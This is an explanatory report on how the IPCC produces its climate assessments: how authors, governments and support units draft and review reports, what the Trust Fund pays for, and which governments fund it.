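# How the IPCC produces global assessments on a small trust fund

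## What the IPCC produces and who does the work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science of climate change for governments. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), founded it in 1988. Its most recent full set of reports runs to about ten thousand pages. Hundreds of scientists wrote the reports, and the member governments, which include nearly every government in the world, went through the main summaries line by line before publication. The IPCC's general cash fund, the Trust Fund, spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025. The scientists' employers, not the Trust Fund, pay their salaries, and governments and UN bodies cover much of the remaining cost outside the fund.

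The IPCC does no research of its own, as its fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) explains. Its authors read what other scientists have published, judge how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree, and state their confidence in each finding using defined terms. The IPCC pays nothing for the satellites, ice cores and climate models behind the findings, which were funded from other budgets. The reports may describe how different policies would affect the climate, but they do not recommend a policy to governments.

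The IPCC works in assessment cycles, each lasting several years and producing one full set of reports. The main part of each set is the assessment report, which has one volume from each of three working groups and a shorter synthesis report that combines their findings. The IPCC also publishes special reports on single subjects, such as the oceans or land use, during the cycle. It completed its first assessment in 1990 and its sixth, AR6, in March 2023, according to the IISD's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). The seventh cycle, AR7, began in July 2023, and governments have not yet agreed when its reports are due.

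### The bodies inside the IPCC

Governments are formally in charge of the IPCC. "The Panel" means the 195 member states meeting in plenary, at least once a year. The Panel agrees by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of every report. It also elects the Bureau, the scientists who lead the IPCC for a cycle. The Bureau includes the IPCC's chair and the co-chairs of each working group.

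Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate. Working Group II covers the effects of climate change on people and nature, and how both can adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. The IPCC also has a Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which writes the methods that countries use to count their emissions.

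The authors do the scientific work, and they have several ranks. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter and lead authors write its sections. Contributing authors supply a passage or specialist information when a chapter team asks. Review editors, usually two to four to a chapter, check that the authors deal properly with outside comments. Many chapters also have a chapter scientist, typically an early-career researcher, who checks facts and references. *Structure*, an older IPCC page about its organisation, calls the IPCC "a huge and yet very small organization": thousands of people contribute, and it pays none of its authors, contributors or reviewers.

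Two kinds of paid staff support them. Each working group has a technical support unit (TSU), which organises the drafting, runs the reviews and produces the volume. The government of the co-chair from a developed country normally hosts and funds the unit. The title page of the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021), the Working Group I volume of AR6, lists 17 people from that group's TSU, including science officers, an IT officer and a science editor. The French government paid for the unit, and the Université Paris-Saclay and two French research institutes gave it administrative and computing support.

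The other paid staff are in the Secretariat in Geneva, a small permanent office that serves the Panel and manages the Trust Fund. WMO houses it, and WMO and UNEP lend it senior staff. The Trust Fund pays for most of its other staff.

### One report from outline to approval

*Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) sets out the steps for producing a report. The Working Group I volume of AR6 took a little over four years to complete them, and it is a good example because the IPCC published a date and a count for almost every stage.

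**Scoping.** In May 2017 experts met in Addis Ababa to draft outlines for all three AR6 volumes. The Bureau had chosen them from nominees put forward by governments, observer organisations and its own members. After such a meeting, the Panel decides whether to produce a report and, if so, sets its outline, schedule and budget. It approved the AR6 outlines in September 2017.

Governments dispute even the outline of a report, which lists its chapter headings and topics. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes how some delegations have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in part because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Authors work from the outline but keep a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

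Several sources fund a scoping meeting. The IPCC's *Preface* to the Working Group II volume names the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa among the hosts and supporters of the group's meetings. The Trust Fund pays for what this reference calls supported journeys, trips by delegates or experts from developing countries and from economies in transition (mostly former communist states). Governments or employers pay for everyone else's travel.

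The IPCC called for author nominations on 15 September 2017 and gave governments and observer organisations six weeks to reply. The working groups' Bureau members chose the authors at a two-day meeting in January 2018. For Working Group I, they picked 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors, a total of 234 people from 64 countries.

Selecting authors costs the IPCC little, since officials in national ministries collect the nominations on their own governments' time, but it creates travel costs later. Under the IPCC's procedures, an author team should reflect the range of scientific views, balance women and men, mix newcomers with experienced members, and include at least one and normally two or more experts from developing countries. About 96 people, or 41 per cent of the Working Group I team, came from developing countries or economies in transition, and the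 Trust Fund pays for their travel.

**Drafting.** The authors meet as a full group at a few lead author meetings over the life of a report and do the rest of the work from home. Working Group I held three of these meetings in person, hosted in turn by the China Meteorological Administration, Environment Canada and Météo-France. Chile had offered to host a fourth in June 2020, but the pandemic prevented it, and the authors worked online from then on. For each meeting, the host supports the event, the Trust Fund pays for supported journeys, and employers continue to pay the authors' salaries. UNEP also provided a library service that gave authors access to the literature.

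Experts reviewed the first draft from 29 April to 23 June 2019, the normal eight weeks under IPCC procedures. Governments receive this draft for information only. Reviewers submitted 23,462 comments, according to an infographic by Corinne Beurtey for the Working Group I TSU. The IPCC does not pay reviewers, who comment in working hours paid for by an employer or in their own time.

**Second review, by experts and governments.** The authors revised the text, and the second draft went out on 2 March 2020. The IPCC had planned to close this review in late April but kept it open until 5 June because of the pandemic. This time governments commented too. Each government sends one combined set of comments through its focal point, the official or office that handles its IPCC business. National administrations therefore do the work of reading a draft of this size. The second draft drew 51,387 comments,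 more than twice as many as the first.

The authors have to take account of the comments, and the IPCC later publishes each comment with the authors' response. Working Group I received 78,007 comments over all rounds, from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments, an average of nearly 400 for each coordinating lead author and lead author. Reviewing drafts and responding to comments is much of the labour in an IPCC report, and hardly any of it appears in the IPCC's accounts.

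From 4 May to 20 June 2021, governments had a last chance to comment in writing on the final draft, this time only on the summary for policymakers. They sent 3,158 comments. The summary is the short text at the front of the volume, about 30 pages in this case, and is the part ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

Government delegates then review the summary in a plenary session of the working group and must agree to every line. The coordinating lead authors attend to make sure the wording stays consistent with the underlying chapters. Once the working group has approved the summary, the Panel can note disagreements and formally accept it, but cannot change it.

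Governments "accept" the chapters, which in IPCC usage means that they regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed it line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and an accepted volume carries a notice that governments have not approved it in detail. This arrangement makes the procedure workable, because no plenary could negotiate 2,391 pages, and negotiating 30 is already difficult.

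The Working Group I approval session, the first that the IPCC held online, lasted from 26 July to 6 August 2021 and took more than 186 hours of meetings, roughly six hours for each page of the summary. Staff from all three TSUs ran it, with help from former interns and chapter scientists. When a session is held in person, governments that can afford it pay for their own delegations, and the Trust Fund pays to bring in delegates from poorer countries.

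The synthesis report follows a similar process. The IPCC chair leads its writing team, and the Panel itself approves the summary line by line. The Panel then adopts the longer text, which the procedures set at 30 to 50 pages, section by section. Adoption is a level of endorsement between approval and acceptance.

### What the sixth cycle produced

The other two working groups went through the same steps and finished in early 2022. Together the three volumes have 7,476 pages and drew 199,637 review comments.

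| AR6 volume | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2,391 | 3,056 | 2,029 |
| Authors and review editors | 234 | 270 | 278 |
| Contributing authors | 615 | more than 675 | 354 |
| Comments on first draft | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 |
| Comments on second draft | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 |
| Comments in final government round | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 |
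| All comments | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 |

The comment counts for Working Groups II and III come from the IPCC's web pages for those volumes. Working Group II's page count is from the citation for the IPCC's *Climate Change 2022* (2022), and Working Group III's is from a library catalogue record. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) reported the number of Working Group III's contributing authors.

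The IPCC says that Working Group III had 278 authors, but the coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors it lists on the same page add up to only 237. The IPCC and others usually quote the larger number.

Besides these three volumes, the cycle produced the synthesis report and three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. Staff of TIB, a German science and technology library, counted all seven by hand for *AR6 Quantification* and arrived at about 10,047 pages, 1,106 authors and 48,400 references. They present these totals as approximate, and the IPCC has no official equivalent.

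The reading behind the pages was larger still. Working Group I assessed more than 14,000 publications and Working Group III more than 18,000.

Funding for the TSUs varied despite the common procedure. France paid for Working Group I's unit. For Working Group II, the German research ministry and the Alfred Wegener Institute, a German polar research centre, supported the main unit, while Germany, Norway and New Zealand helped fund a second office in Durban, South Africa, the home country of the other co-chair. Norway's environment agency also supported the graphics in Working Group I's summary. Governments offered this support case by case, and no scale of fees required it. The table below shows the usual division of work and cost.

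| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on outlines and budget, approve summaries | Government delegates in the Panel and working groups | Their own governments; the Trust Fund for supported journeys |
| Draft the outline | Experts whom the Bureau selects | Employers for their time; the Trust Fund for supported journeys; hosts for support with the meeting |
| Write and revise the chapters | Coordinating lead authors, lead authors and contributing authors | Their employers |
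| Attend lead author meetings | Lead authors and review editors | The Trust Fund for supported journeys; governments or employers for other travel |
| Host lead author meetings | National agencies and institutes | Host governments and institutions |
| Review the drafts | Outside experts and government officials | Employers, governments, or the reviewers themselves in unpaid time |
| Organise, edit and produce a volume | Technical support unit | Usually the government of the developed-country co-chair |
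| Serve the Panel and manage the Trust Fund | Secretariat in Geneva | The Trust Fund; WMO and UNEP for offices and some senior staff |

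## What the Trust Fund pays for

The Trust Fund pays for travel, meetings, a small office in Geneva, and some publishing and publicity. Each year the Secretariat drafts a budget, a group of government representatives called the Financial Task Team reviews it, and the Panel approves it. In the 2025 to 2028 programme and budget document for the Panel's October 2025 session in Lima, the Secretariat requested CHF 12.06 million for 2026, including CHF 3.18 million for its own costs (IPCC, 2025). The Panel approved CHF 10.84 million, according to the draft report of the session (IPCC, 2026).

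The budget has four categories. "Governing bodies" covers sessions of the Panel and the Bureau. A second category covers meetings of authors and other experts. "Other expenditure" covers communication, editing, software and smaller items. "Secretariat" covers staff and office costs.

| CHF million | 2025 approved | 2026 requested | 2026 approved | 2027 forecast | 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
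| Governing bodies | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Author and expert meetings | 2.86 | 4.84 | 4.79 | 5.12 | 1.31 |
| Other expenditure | 2.46 | 2.02 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 2.15 |
| Secretariat | 2.88 | 3.18 | 2.88 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Total | 10.31 | 12.06 | 10.84 | 12.46 | 9.81 |

The last two columns show the forecasts that the Secretariat brought to Lima. Governments agreed a budget for 2027 only in December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The forecasts assume that authors finish most of their drafting in 2027 and that governments approve the three working group reports in 2028, a timetable the Panel has never adopted. The forecast cost of author meetings therefore falls by about three-quarters from 2027 to 2028, while the cost of governing bodies rises by a third because each approval needs its own Panel session.

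In Lima, the Panel cut the request for 2026 by CHF 1.22 million. The largest cut, CHF 514,800, was to technical editing in five languages. The IPCC was behind on this work for AR6, and the Panel told the Secretariat to concentrate on the summaries for policymakers and the glossaries. The Panel also removed CHF 270,000 for data services and CHF 80,000 for distributing publications, and postponed a new CHF 300,000 charge from WMO. It cut only CHF 56,160 from meetings, the cost of 12 supported journeys.

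### How the Secretariat prices a meeting

The Secretariat budgets for meetings using a few standard rates. It allows CHF 4,000 for each supported journey, wherever the traveller starts. For a Panel session it allows CHF 70,000 a day on top of travel, and for a Bureau session CHF 30,000 a day. For author and expert meetings, it adds 17 per cent of the travel cost as a contingency for meeting costs, instead of using a daily rate.

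A Working Group II lead author meeting in the current cycle has 130 supported journeys, so the sum runs as follows:

- travel: 130 × CHF 4,000 = CHF 520,000
- meeting costs: 17 per cent of CHF 520,000 = CHF 88,400
- total: CHF 608,400

Each supported author therefore adds CHF 4,680 to the budget. An author from a rich country adds nothing, because their government or employer pays the fare and the Secretariat calculates the contingency only on supported travel. A meeting's budget depends on how many authors come from developing countries and economies in transition, not on the total size of the team.

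The journeys budgeted for AR7 roughly match the number of authors from developing countries and economies in transition. Working Group I selected 193 experts, 46 per cent of them from these countries. That is about 89 people, and the Secretariat budgeted 90 journeys for their first meeting. In Working Group III the share was 52 per cent of 222 experts, or about 115 people, and the Secretariat budgeted 105 journeys. Broader participation has been a goal of the Panel for years, and under these rates its cost rises in direct proportion. The three groups had 664 authors in total, and the Secretariat budgeted 325 journeys and CHF 1.52 million for their first joint meeting, planned for Paris in December 2025.

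A four-day Panel session works out differently:

- travel: 120 × CHF 4,000 = CHF 480,000
- session costs: 4 × CHF 70,000 = CHF 280,000
- total: CHF 760,000

A fifth day brings the total to CHF 830,000. The 120 journeys allow for one delegate from each eligible country. Governments complained in Lima that one person cannot keep up with a Panel session, because contact groups, smaller meetings where delegates negotiate particular issues, often run at the same time. In the IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025), the Secretariat calculated that funding a second delegate would double travel costs to CHF 960,000 a session. This would add CHF 2.88 million for the six sessions due to approve reports between 2026 and 2029, or CHF 4.32 million for all nine sessions in those years. Governments broadly supported the cheaper version, but several pointed to the fund's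 deficits, and the Panel postponed the decision.

### The approved budget for 2026

The table below groups the lines that the Panel approved for 2026 and counts the supported journeys in each group.

| Budget lines | Supported journeys | CHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two Panel sessions of four days | 240 | 1,520,000 |
| Two Bureau sessions | 62 | 368,000 |
| One session of the inventories task force's own bureau | 10 | 46,800 |
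| Attendance at UN climate and other UN meetings | 20 | 80,000 |
| Lead author meetings for the three working group reports | 430 | 2,012,400 |
| Author meetings for a special report on cities | 125 | 585,000 |
| Inventories task force: author, expert and user meetings | 326 | 1,525,680 |
| Other expert meetings and workshops | 142 | 664,560 |
| Communication and outreach | – | 526,760 |
| Editing, translation, publications and distribution | – | 267,890 |
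| Support for co-chairs | – | 200,000 |
| Inventory software and emission factor database | – | 116,800 |
| Audit, web hosting and advice on conflicts of interest | – | 48,128 |
| Secretariat | – | 2,881,139 |
| Total | 1,355 | 10,843,157 |

Almost a third of the money for author and expert meetings goes to the task force on greenhouse gas inventories. The task force is writing two methodology reports, one on short-lived substances that affect the climate and one on carbon dioxide removal and carbon capture. The fund also pays to maintain the software and database that the task force provides to national officials who compile emission inventories. By July 2025, 65 countries had submitted their first inventories under the Paris Agreement, and about two-thirds of them had used the software in some way.

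Communication costs about twice as much as editing, translating and distributing reports. Its largest items are CHF 168,000 for travel to outreach events and CHF 100,000 for a pavilion at the annual UN climate conference. This is partly because the IPCC has no major report to publish in 2026. The Secretariat forecasts that the budget for publications and translations will rise from CHF 100,000 in 2026 to CHF 500,000 in 2028.

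Co-chairs can ask for CHF 50,000 a year in support. The 2025 budget included a similar but larger item, CHF 904,508 for the Malaysian office of Working Group III's TSU. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States gave that money for this purpose, so the Panel could not spend it on anything else.

### How much of the money pays for travel from poorer countries

In a March 2026 paper on fundraising, the IPCC Secretariat stated that most of the fund's resources support the participation of developing countries and economies in transition (IPCC 2026). This can be checked against the budget. The October request for 2026 included 1,367 supported journeys at CHF 4,000 each, which come to CHF 5.47 million, or 45 per cent of the total. The approved budget includes 1,355 journeys, 12 fewer, at a cost of CHF 5.42 million, almost exactly half of the smaller total.

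Whether that amounts to "most" depends on how one counts the 17 per cent for meeting costs. Including the contingency raises the share in the approved budget to 56 per cent. Counting at least some of the contingency seems fair, because the Secretariat uses it to support meetings in developing countries. The daily cost of Panel sessions is harder to assign, because every government attends them.

The Secretariat's claim does not hold for 2024, the latest year with audited accounts. The IPCC's *Audit of 2024 Financial Statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) puts travel of all kinds at CHF 2.13 million, and salaries, benefits and interpreters' fees at CHF 3.05 million. No lead author meetings took place that year, which kept travel spending low, while the Secretariat's payroll was much the same as in any other year. The claim fits years of heavy drafting, such as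 2026, better than it fits the whole cycle.

### Why spending falls short of the budget

The IPCC regularly spends about a third less than it budgets. In 2025 the Panel approved CHF 10.3 million and the fund spent CHF 6.9 million, according to the Secretariat's preliminary figures. In 2024 the fund spent CHF 5.5 million against a budget of CHF 8.4 million. The shortfall was larger against the earlier 2024 budget of about CHF 10.3 million, which the Panel revised in February 2025, after the year was over.

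The shortfall is much larger for meetings than for staff:

| | Budget (CHF) | Spent (CHF) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60th Panel session, 2024 | 760,000 | 495,000 | 65% |
| 61st Panel session, 2024 | 900,000 | 616,000 | 68% |
| Two Bureau sessions, 2024 | 368,000 | 175,000 | 48% |
| AR7 scoping meeting, 2024 | 561,600 | 291,000 | 52% |
| Workshop on inventory software, 2024 | 645,840 | 319,000 | 49% |
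| All Secretariat costs, 2024 | 2,881,139 | 2,536,000 | 88% |

The notes to the 2024 accounts give several reasons. Fewer people came to the expert meetings than the Secretariat had planned for. Some host countries paid costs that the IPCC had expected to cover, and the Secretariat saved money by holding two meetings back to back in one place. Two planned activities did not happen. For 2025, the IPCC lists further savings from less staff travel, outside money for conference pavilions, and a junior Secretariat post left vacant.

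The standard rates also look high. The Secretariat told the Lima session that Working Group I's third lead author meeting for AR6, held in person, had cost the IPCC at most CHF 271,084. At the standard rates, the same group's first AR7 meeting came to CHF 421,200. The comparison is rough, because the meetings were years apart and may have had different numbers of supported authors, but it is consistent with the table.

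Working Group I held its fourth AR6 meeting online, which cost the fund close to nothing, but this did not persuade many of the delegates in Lima. Some objected that the Secretariat had compared only money and emissions, ignoring the poor connections, unreliable electricity and time zones that make online meetings hardest for the people whose travel the fund exists to support. Others wanted more hybrid meetings, partly to save money.

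Governments know that the budget overstates spending. Some suggested in Lima that the Secretariat could use actual costs from 2025 to improve its estimates. The Panel decided to keep the standard rates, noting that spending might turn out lower. One reason for caution is that the fund has to be able to pay if every eligible delegate comes and the host contributes little. But this makes the approved total a poor guide to what an assessment requires. Comparisons with other organisations are better based on what the IPCC actually spent, which was CHF 5.5 million in 2024 and CHF 6.9 million in 2025.

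For 2026 the Secretariat expects to spend CHF 8.8 million after its usual savings, or 81 per cent of the approved budget. If it spent the same share as in the previous two years, the figure would be closer to CHF 7.2 million. Approving a budget does not guarantee the income to cover it. At the Bonn climate meetings in 2026, the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, said that only 19 per cent of the year's budget had arrived, the Pacific news service PINA reported.

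### The Secretariat and the two bodies behind it

The Secretariat had 17 staff in November 2024, plus two early-career junior professional officers. Between the Panel's sessions of February and October 2025, it arranged travel for about 296 participants in author meetings, expert meetings and outreach events, and worked on 27 legal agreements. It also built the website that governments used to nominate authors for AR7, without buying commercial software.

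Staff account for most of the Secretariat's budget. In 2025 it allotted CHF 2.39 million to established posts and CHF 146,400 to temporary staff. WMO charged the fund CHF 300,000, of which CHF 150,000 was for administrative services, CHF 100,000 for computing and communications, and CHF 50,000 for utilities. Another CHF 27,000 went to training and miscellaneous expenses, and CHF 15,800 to travel for fundraising.

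These figures leave out the two most senior people in the office. In 2024, WMO paid CHF 291,000 for the Secretary of the IPCC, and UNEP paid CHF 259,000 for the Deputy Secretary. WMO also provided the offices, which the accounts value at CHF 216,000. If the fund had paid for this support, worth CHF 766,000 in total, it would have spent about 14 per cent more that year.

The IPCC has no bank account of its own, so WMO also holds its money and manages it under WMO's financial rules. WMO provides administrative services free of charge under its agreement with UNEP on running the IPCC. The 2024 accounts give no value for these services, on the grounds that they could not be quantified.

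Within months of those accounts, WMO proposed that from 2026 the fund should pay a further CHF 300,000 a year for part of this help, which WMO had until then given free. That would have doubled WMO's charges to CHF 600,000, and it accounts for the whole increase the Secretariat requested for itself, from CHF 2.88 million to CHF 3.18 million. Governments asked for an explanation, and a WMO representative joined the Financial Task Team to provide one. The Panel then left the money out of the 2026 budget and deferred the question to its 65th session, citing the state of the fund.

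That session began in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026) reported in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the IPCC's chair suspended it with the budget unresolved. In its March 2026 projections, the Secretariat had assumed that WMO's charges would stay at CHF 300,000 a year until 2029.

The sum is small by the standards of a UN agency, but more than the fund will spend on editing, translating and distributing reports in 2026. In-kind support keeps the IPCC's budget low only while the organisations providing it are willing to bear the cost, and WMO proposed passing some of that cost back to the IPCC.

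### What the fund does not buy

The largest omission is the unpaid work of writing and reviewing, which the IPCC leaves out of its accounts because it has no reliable way to value it. The accounts also exclude the TSUs, which the Secretariat does not control. Most host governments pay their units directly, but Japan sends the money for the inventories task force's unit through the Trust Fund.

Hosts often provide meeting facilities. In the first half of 2025, China provided them for a Panel session in Hangzhou, Japan for an author meeting in Osaka, and Spain for one in Bilbao.

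The IPCC's Data Distribution Centre, run from several countries, stores and shares data used in the reports. Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States support it. The Trust Fund's 2025 budget included CHF 270,236 for the centre, but the Secretariat treats such help as exceptional, and the Panel approved none for 2026.

Authors also need access to journals, which the fund does not pay for. Four publishers accounted for two-thirds of the journal citations in AR6. In 2025 the IPCC's chair reached agreements in principle with Elsevier and Springer Nature to open their journals to IPCC authors. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, paid for a programme to recruit chapter scientists from developing countries. A separate fund, which the IPCC started with its money from the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, pays for scholarships for young climate researchers. It held CHF 1.7 million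 in August 2025.

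## Which governments pay into the fund

About four-fifths of the money paid into the Trust Fund since 1989 has come from voluntary contributions by national governments, and most of the rest from the European Union and UN bodies. Under the financial procedures of the IPCC (2011), members' contributions are due on 1 January each year, but no rule sets the amount. A government that gives nothing builds up no arrears and loses no rights. It can still nominate authors, join the consensus on the budget and, if its country is eligible, send a delegate to Panel sessions at the fund's expense. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a member that falls two years behind on its assessed contributions can lose its vote.

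In 2024, 26 of the IPCC's 195 member governments (13 per cent) paid into the fund, as did the European Union, UNEP and the UN climate convention. The IPCC's table of contributions from 1989 to June 2025 lists payments from 62 governments, but none from India or Brazil.

### The main donors

The fund took in CHF 177.2 million over those 36 years. The United States gave CHF 53.4 million, or 30 per cent, and the five largest donors together gave 58 per cent.

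| Donor | 1989 to June 2025, CHF million | Share | 2018 to 2024, CHF million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.39 | 30% | 7.00 | 13% |
| European Union | 12.57 | 7% | 7.51 | 14% |
| UN climate convention | 12.54 | 7% | 2.92 | 6% |
| Germany | 12.14 | 7% | 2.39 | 5% |
| France | 11.33 | 6% | 6.69 | 13% |
| Norway | 9.69 | 5% | 5.82 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 7.87 | 4% | 0.69 | 1% |
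| Canada | 6.23 | 4% | 1.45 | 3% |
| Japan | 6.10 | 3% | 1.77 | 3% |
| China | 0.29 | 0.2% | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.02 | 0.01% | 0 | 0% |
| All donors | 177.24 | 100% | 52.04 | 100% |

The United States gave 39 per cent of contributions up to the end of 2016. It cut its funding in 2017 and later resumed at a lower level, while the EU, France and Norway gave much more than before. From 2018 to 2024 the five largest donors gave 58 per cent, the same share as before, with Norway replacing Germany among them.

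Size and wealth explain little of this pattern. Norway, with fewer than six million people, has given about 34 times as much as China, which paid CHF 17,940 in 2024 and nothing in the two years before. Saudi Arabia has paid a total of CHF 16,500, all before 2010, which is enough for four supported journeys. Russia has contributed once, pledging CHF 300,000 in 2018.

The ranking also leaves out much of what governments contribute. Japan has sent another CHF 41.2 million through the fund since 1989 to pay for the technical support unit it hosts for the inventories task force. With that money included, Japan has paid CHF 47.3 million and ranks second, after the United States. China has also helped to fund a technical support unit and hosted meetings.

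The UN climate convention's payment is unusual because it comes from another treaty body and arrives almost every year. The IPCC's procedures list it as a standing source of income, and in most years since 2012 it has been about CHF 230,000 to CHF 320,000. The convention charges its members on the UN scale, so some governments that give the IPCC nothing may be supporting it indirectly. The procedures also provide for yearly cash from WMO and UNEP, but this has been less regular. The table shows no WMO contribution for 2022, 2023 or 2024.

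### Why the yearly totals mislead

The table shows contributions falling from CHF 13.8 million in 2018 to CHF 5.4 million in 2019, but much of the drop comes from an accounting rule. The IPCC follows international standards for public bodies and records a contribution as income once the agreement with the donor becomes binding (IPCC, 2017). If a government promises money for several years without conditions, the whole sum can go into the first year's accounts.

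According to the table's notes, about CHF 6.5 million of the 2018 total arrived in later years. France paid CHF 4.7 million of this, at nearly CHF 1.2 million a year from 2019 to 2022, but the table shows no French contribution for any of those years. The table likewise lists CHF 1.4 million from Germany in 2011 and nothing for the next three years, although Germany paid the sum in four equal instalments.

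The rule has confused governments as well. In 2011 the IPCC recorded CHF 8.6 million in income, but its cash reserves fell from CHF 13.4 million to CHF 10.4 million because donors had not yet paid all of it. In the IPCC's *Collated comments from members of the Ad Hoc Task Group* (2017), the United Kingdom asked twice for an explanation of the fall. Germany called the yearly figures misleading and asked the IPCC to count money when it arrived.

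The table can also understate a year's receipts. For 2017, the IPCC's *Resource Mobilization* (2018) lists CHF 5.1 million, while the table has CHF 4.6 million, partly because some of the money had already appeared under 2016. An average over several years is more reliable. From 2018 to 2024, contributions averaged CHF 7.4 million a year, with annual totals ranging from CHF 4.1 million to CHF 13.8 million.

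### Earmarked and conditional money

Most contributions go into a common pool that the Panel can spend on anything in its budget. In 2017 the IPCC described earmarked contributions as rare, citing the cost of hosting a particular meeting as an example. They have since become more important. Earmarked money for the Malaysian office of Working Group III's Technical Support Unit equals almost 9 per cent of the approved 2025 budget. Australia's entire payment in the first half of 2025, CHF 96,219, was for this office.

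Some money also comes with conditions, and the IPCC does not count it as income until it has met them. In mid-2025 it was still holding CHF 64,854 from France on these terms. The IPCC may also have to give conditional money back, as it did in 2009, when it returned CHF 64,246 to the European Commission, which had rejected some of the IPCC's spending.

Earmarking lets a donor support work it cares about and show its own parliament what the money bought. But a total that includes earmarked money overstates what the Panel can spend on travel and meetings. Saudi Arabia told the task group on financial stability that it opposed all earmarking.

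### The free-rider problem

Anyone can read an IPCC report, whether or not their government helped pay for it. A finance ministry can therefore reason that the reports will appear anyway and that its contribution would make little difference. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it affects even governments that do pay.

The IPCC (2018) asked governments what kept them from contributing, and 12 replied. One said that other countries' failure to pay discouraged it from giving more, and warned that regular donors might eventually cut back or stop. Others saw a risk that if existing donors gave more, countries thinking of starting might decide that the fund did not need their money.

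Several finance ministries found it hard to release money without an invoice, which the IPCC did not routinely send because contributions were voluntary. The task group's co-chairs suggested that these governments name an amount and ask the Secretariat to invoice them for it.

The task group also calculated in its 2017 report what each member would owe if the IPCC split its budget according to WMO's scale of assessed contributions, which depends largely on the size of a country's economy. The table below compares those amounts with what governments gave in 2016.

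| Government | Contribution for 2016, CHF | Share of the 2016 budget on WMO's scale, CHF |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,964,000 | 1,537,047 |
| Japan | 162,000 | 757,180 |
| Germany | 321,859 | 499,115 |
| France | 87,273 | 390,642 |
| United Kingdom | 138,961 | 361,575 |
| China | 9,820 | 359,448 |
| Brazil | 0 | 204,892 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 60,262 |
| Norway | 57,887 | 59,553 |
| India | 0 | 46,792 |

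These shares are somewhat high because they add up to the full budget, and the IPCC regularly spends about a third less than that. Even so, the United States paid more than its share, while several large European donors and Japan paid well below theirs. Free riders therefore included some countries that contributed.

Contributions from poor countries make almost no difference to the total. On the scale for 2017, more than half of the members would have owed the minimum of CHF 1,667 each, which is less than half the standard cost of one supported journey. Their combined payments would have come to about 2 per cent of the budget. Brazil, China and Russia together would have owed CHF 1.2 million.

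### Assessed contributions

The most direct answer is to make payment compulsory. The IPCC's *Pros and Cons of the Funding Options* (2017), a table by some members of the task group with comments from governments, lists the advantages: the IPCC could plan ahead, more countries would pay, and no donor would pose a conflict of interest. The fund would also depend less on the United States, which supplied about 45 per cent of contributions in 2016 but would have owed 22 per cent on WMO's scale.

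The United States objected even to discussing assessed contributions, saying the Panel had already decided against them, and asked the task group to delete the country-by-country calculation. Saudi Arabia rejected any mandatory payment. Saint Lucia, a heavily indebted island state, worried about adding to its obligations, and Canada warned that some countries might withdraw from the IPCC's work.

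Germany and Japan raised probably the hardest practical problem, how to treat in-kind contributions. Japan would still be paying more than CHF 1.2 million a year for the inventories task force's unit on top of its assessed share. A fair scale would have to credit such support, along with hosting meetings and releasing scientists to write, much of which the IPCC cannot value. A scale also could not force a government to pay, though it would show how much that government had failed to give.

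The IPCC had already drafted a milder version in its 2011 procedures, which contain a paragraph on an "indicative scale" based on the UN's. Each member would give between 0.01 and 25 per cent of the total, and the least developed countries would give only the minimum. The Panel put off a decision, so the paragraph has no force. In 2017 Germany suggested printing each country's notional share in the regular budget papers, even if payment stayed voluntary. This would be cheap and would show governments what a reasonable contribution would be.

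### Multi-year pledges

Multi-year pledges make income more predictable without any change to the IPCC's rules. Australia pointed out that a government can make one even when it cannot afford to give more. France promised support for the whole AR6 cycle, and Denmark paid its 2018 pledge in instalments until 2022.

Many governments budget one year at a time, and some have rules that forbid multi-year pledges. Such pledges also do little to reduce free riding, since the governments most likely to make them already contribute.

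### Private and philanthropic money

Foundations, companies and the public could provide new money without governments having to contribute more. The task group estimated that crowdfunding would raise about USD 150 million a year if one person in a hundred worldwide gave USD 2. France gave a more modest example, in which one person in a thousand would give USD 1, raising USD 7.5 million. Neither figure is based on evidence that people would donate.

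Private donors have given the fund less than CHF 100,000 in total. Most of this came from the Rockefeller Foundation before 2010, and the Trottier Family Foundation gave CHF 21,582 in 2025 for the IPCC's data centre. Foundations have been more willing to support the separate scholarship fund.

The main objection to private funding concerns independence. IPCC reports assess technologies and policies that can make or lose companies a great deal of money, so a corporate donation could damage trust in a report even if the donor had no influence on it. Sweden opposed private money for the core budget. Members of the task group also feared that appeals to outside donors would draw attention to governments' unwillingness to pay.

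Governments that were open to corporate money disagreed about which companies to accept it from. Saudi Arabia wanted to exclude only industries such as arms, tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and companies that violate human rights or child labour rules. This would have allowed oil companies to contribute. Germany wanted to bar renewable energy companies and any other business with an interest in the reports' subject matter, which would have excluded a large part of the world economy.

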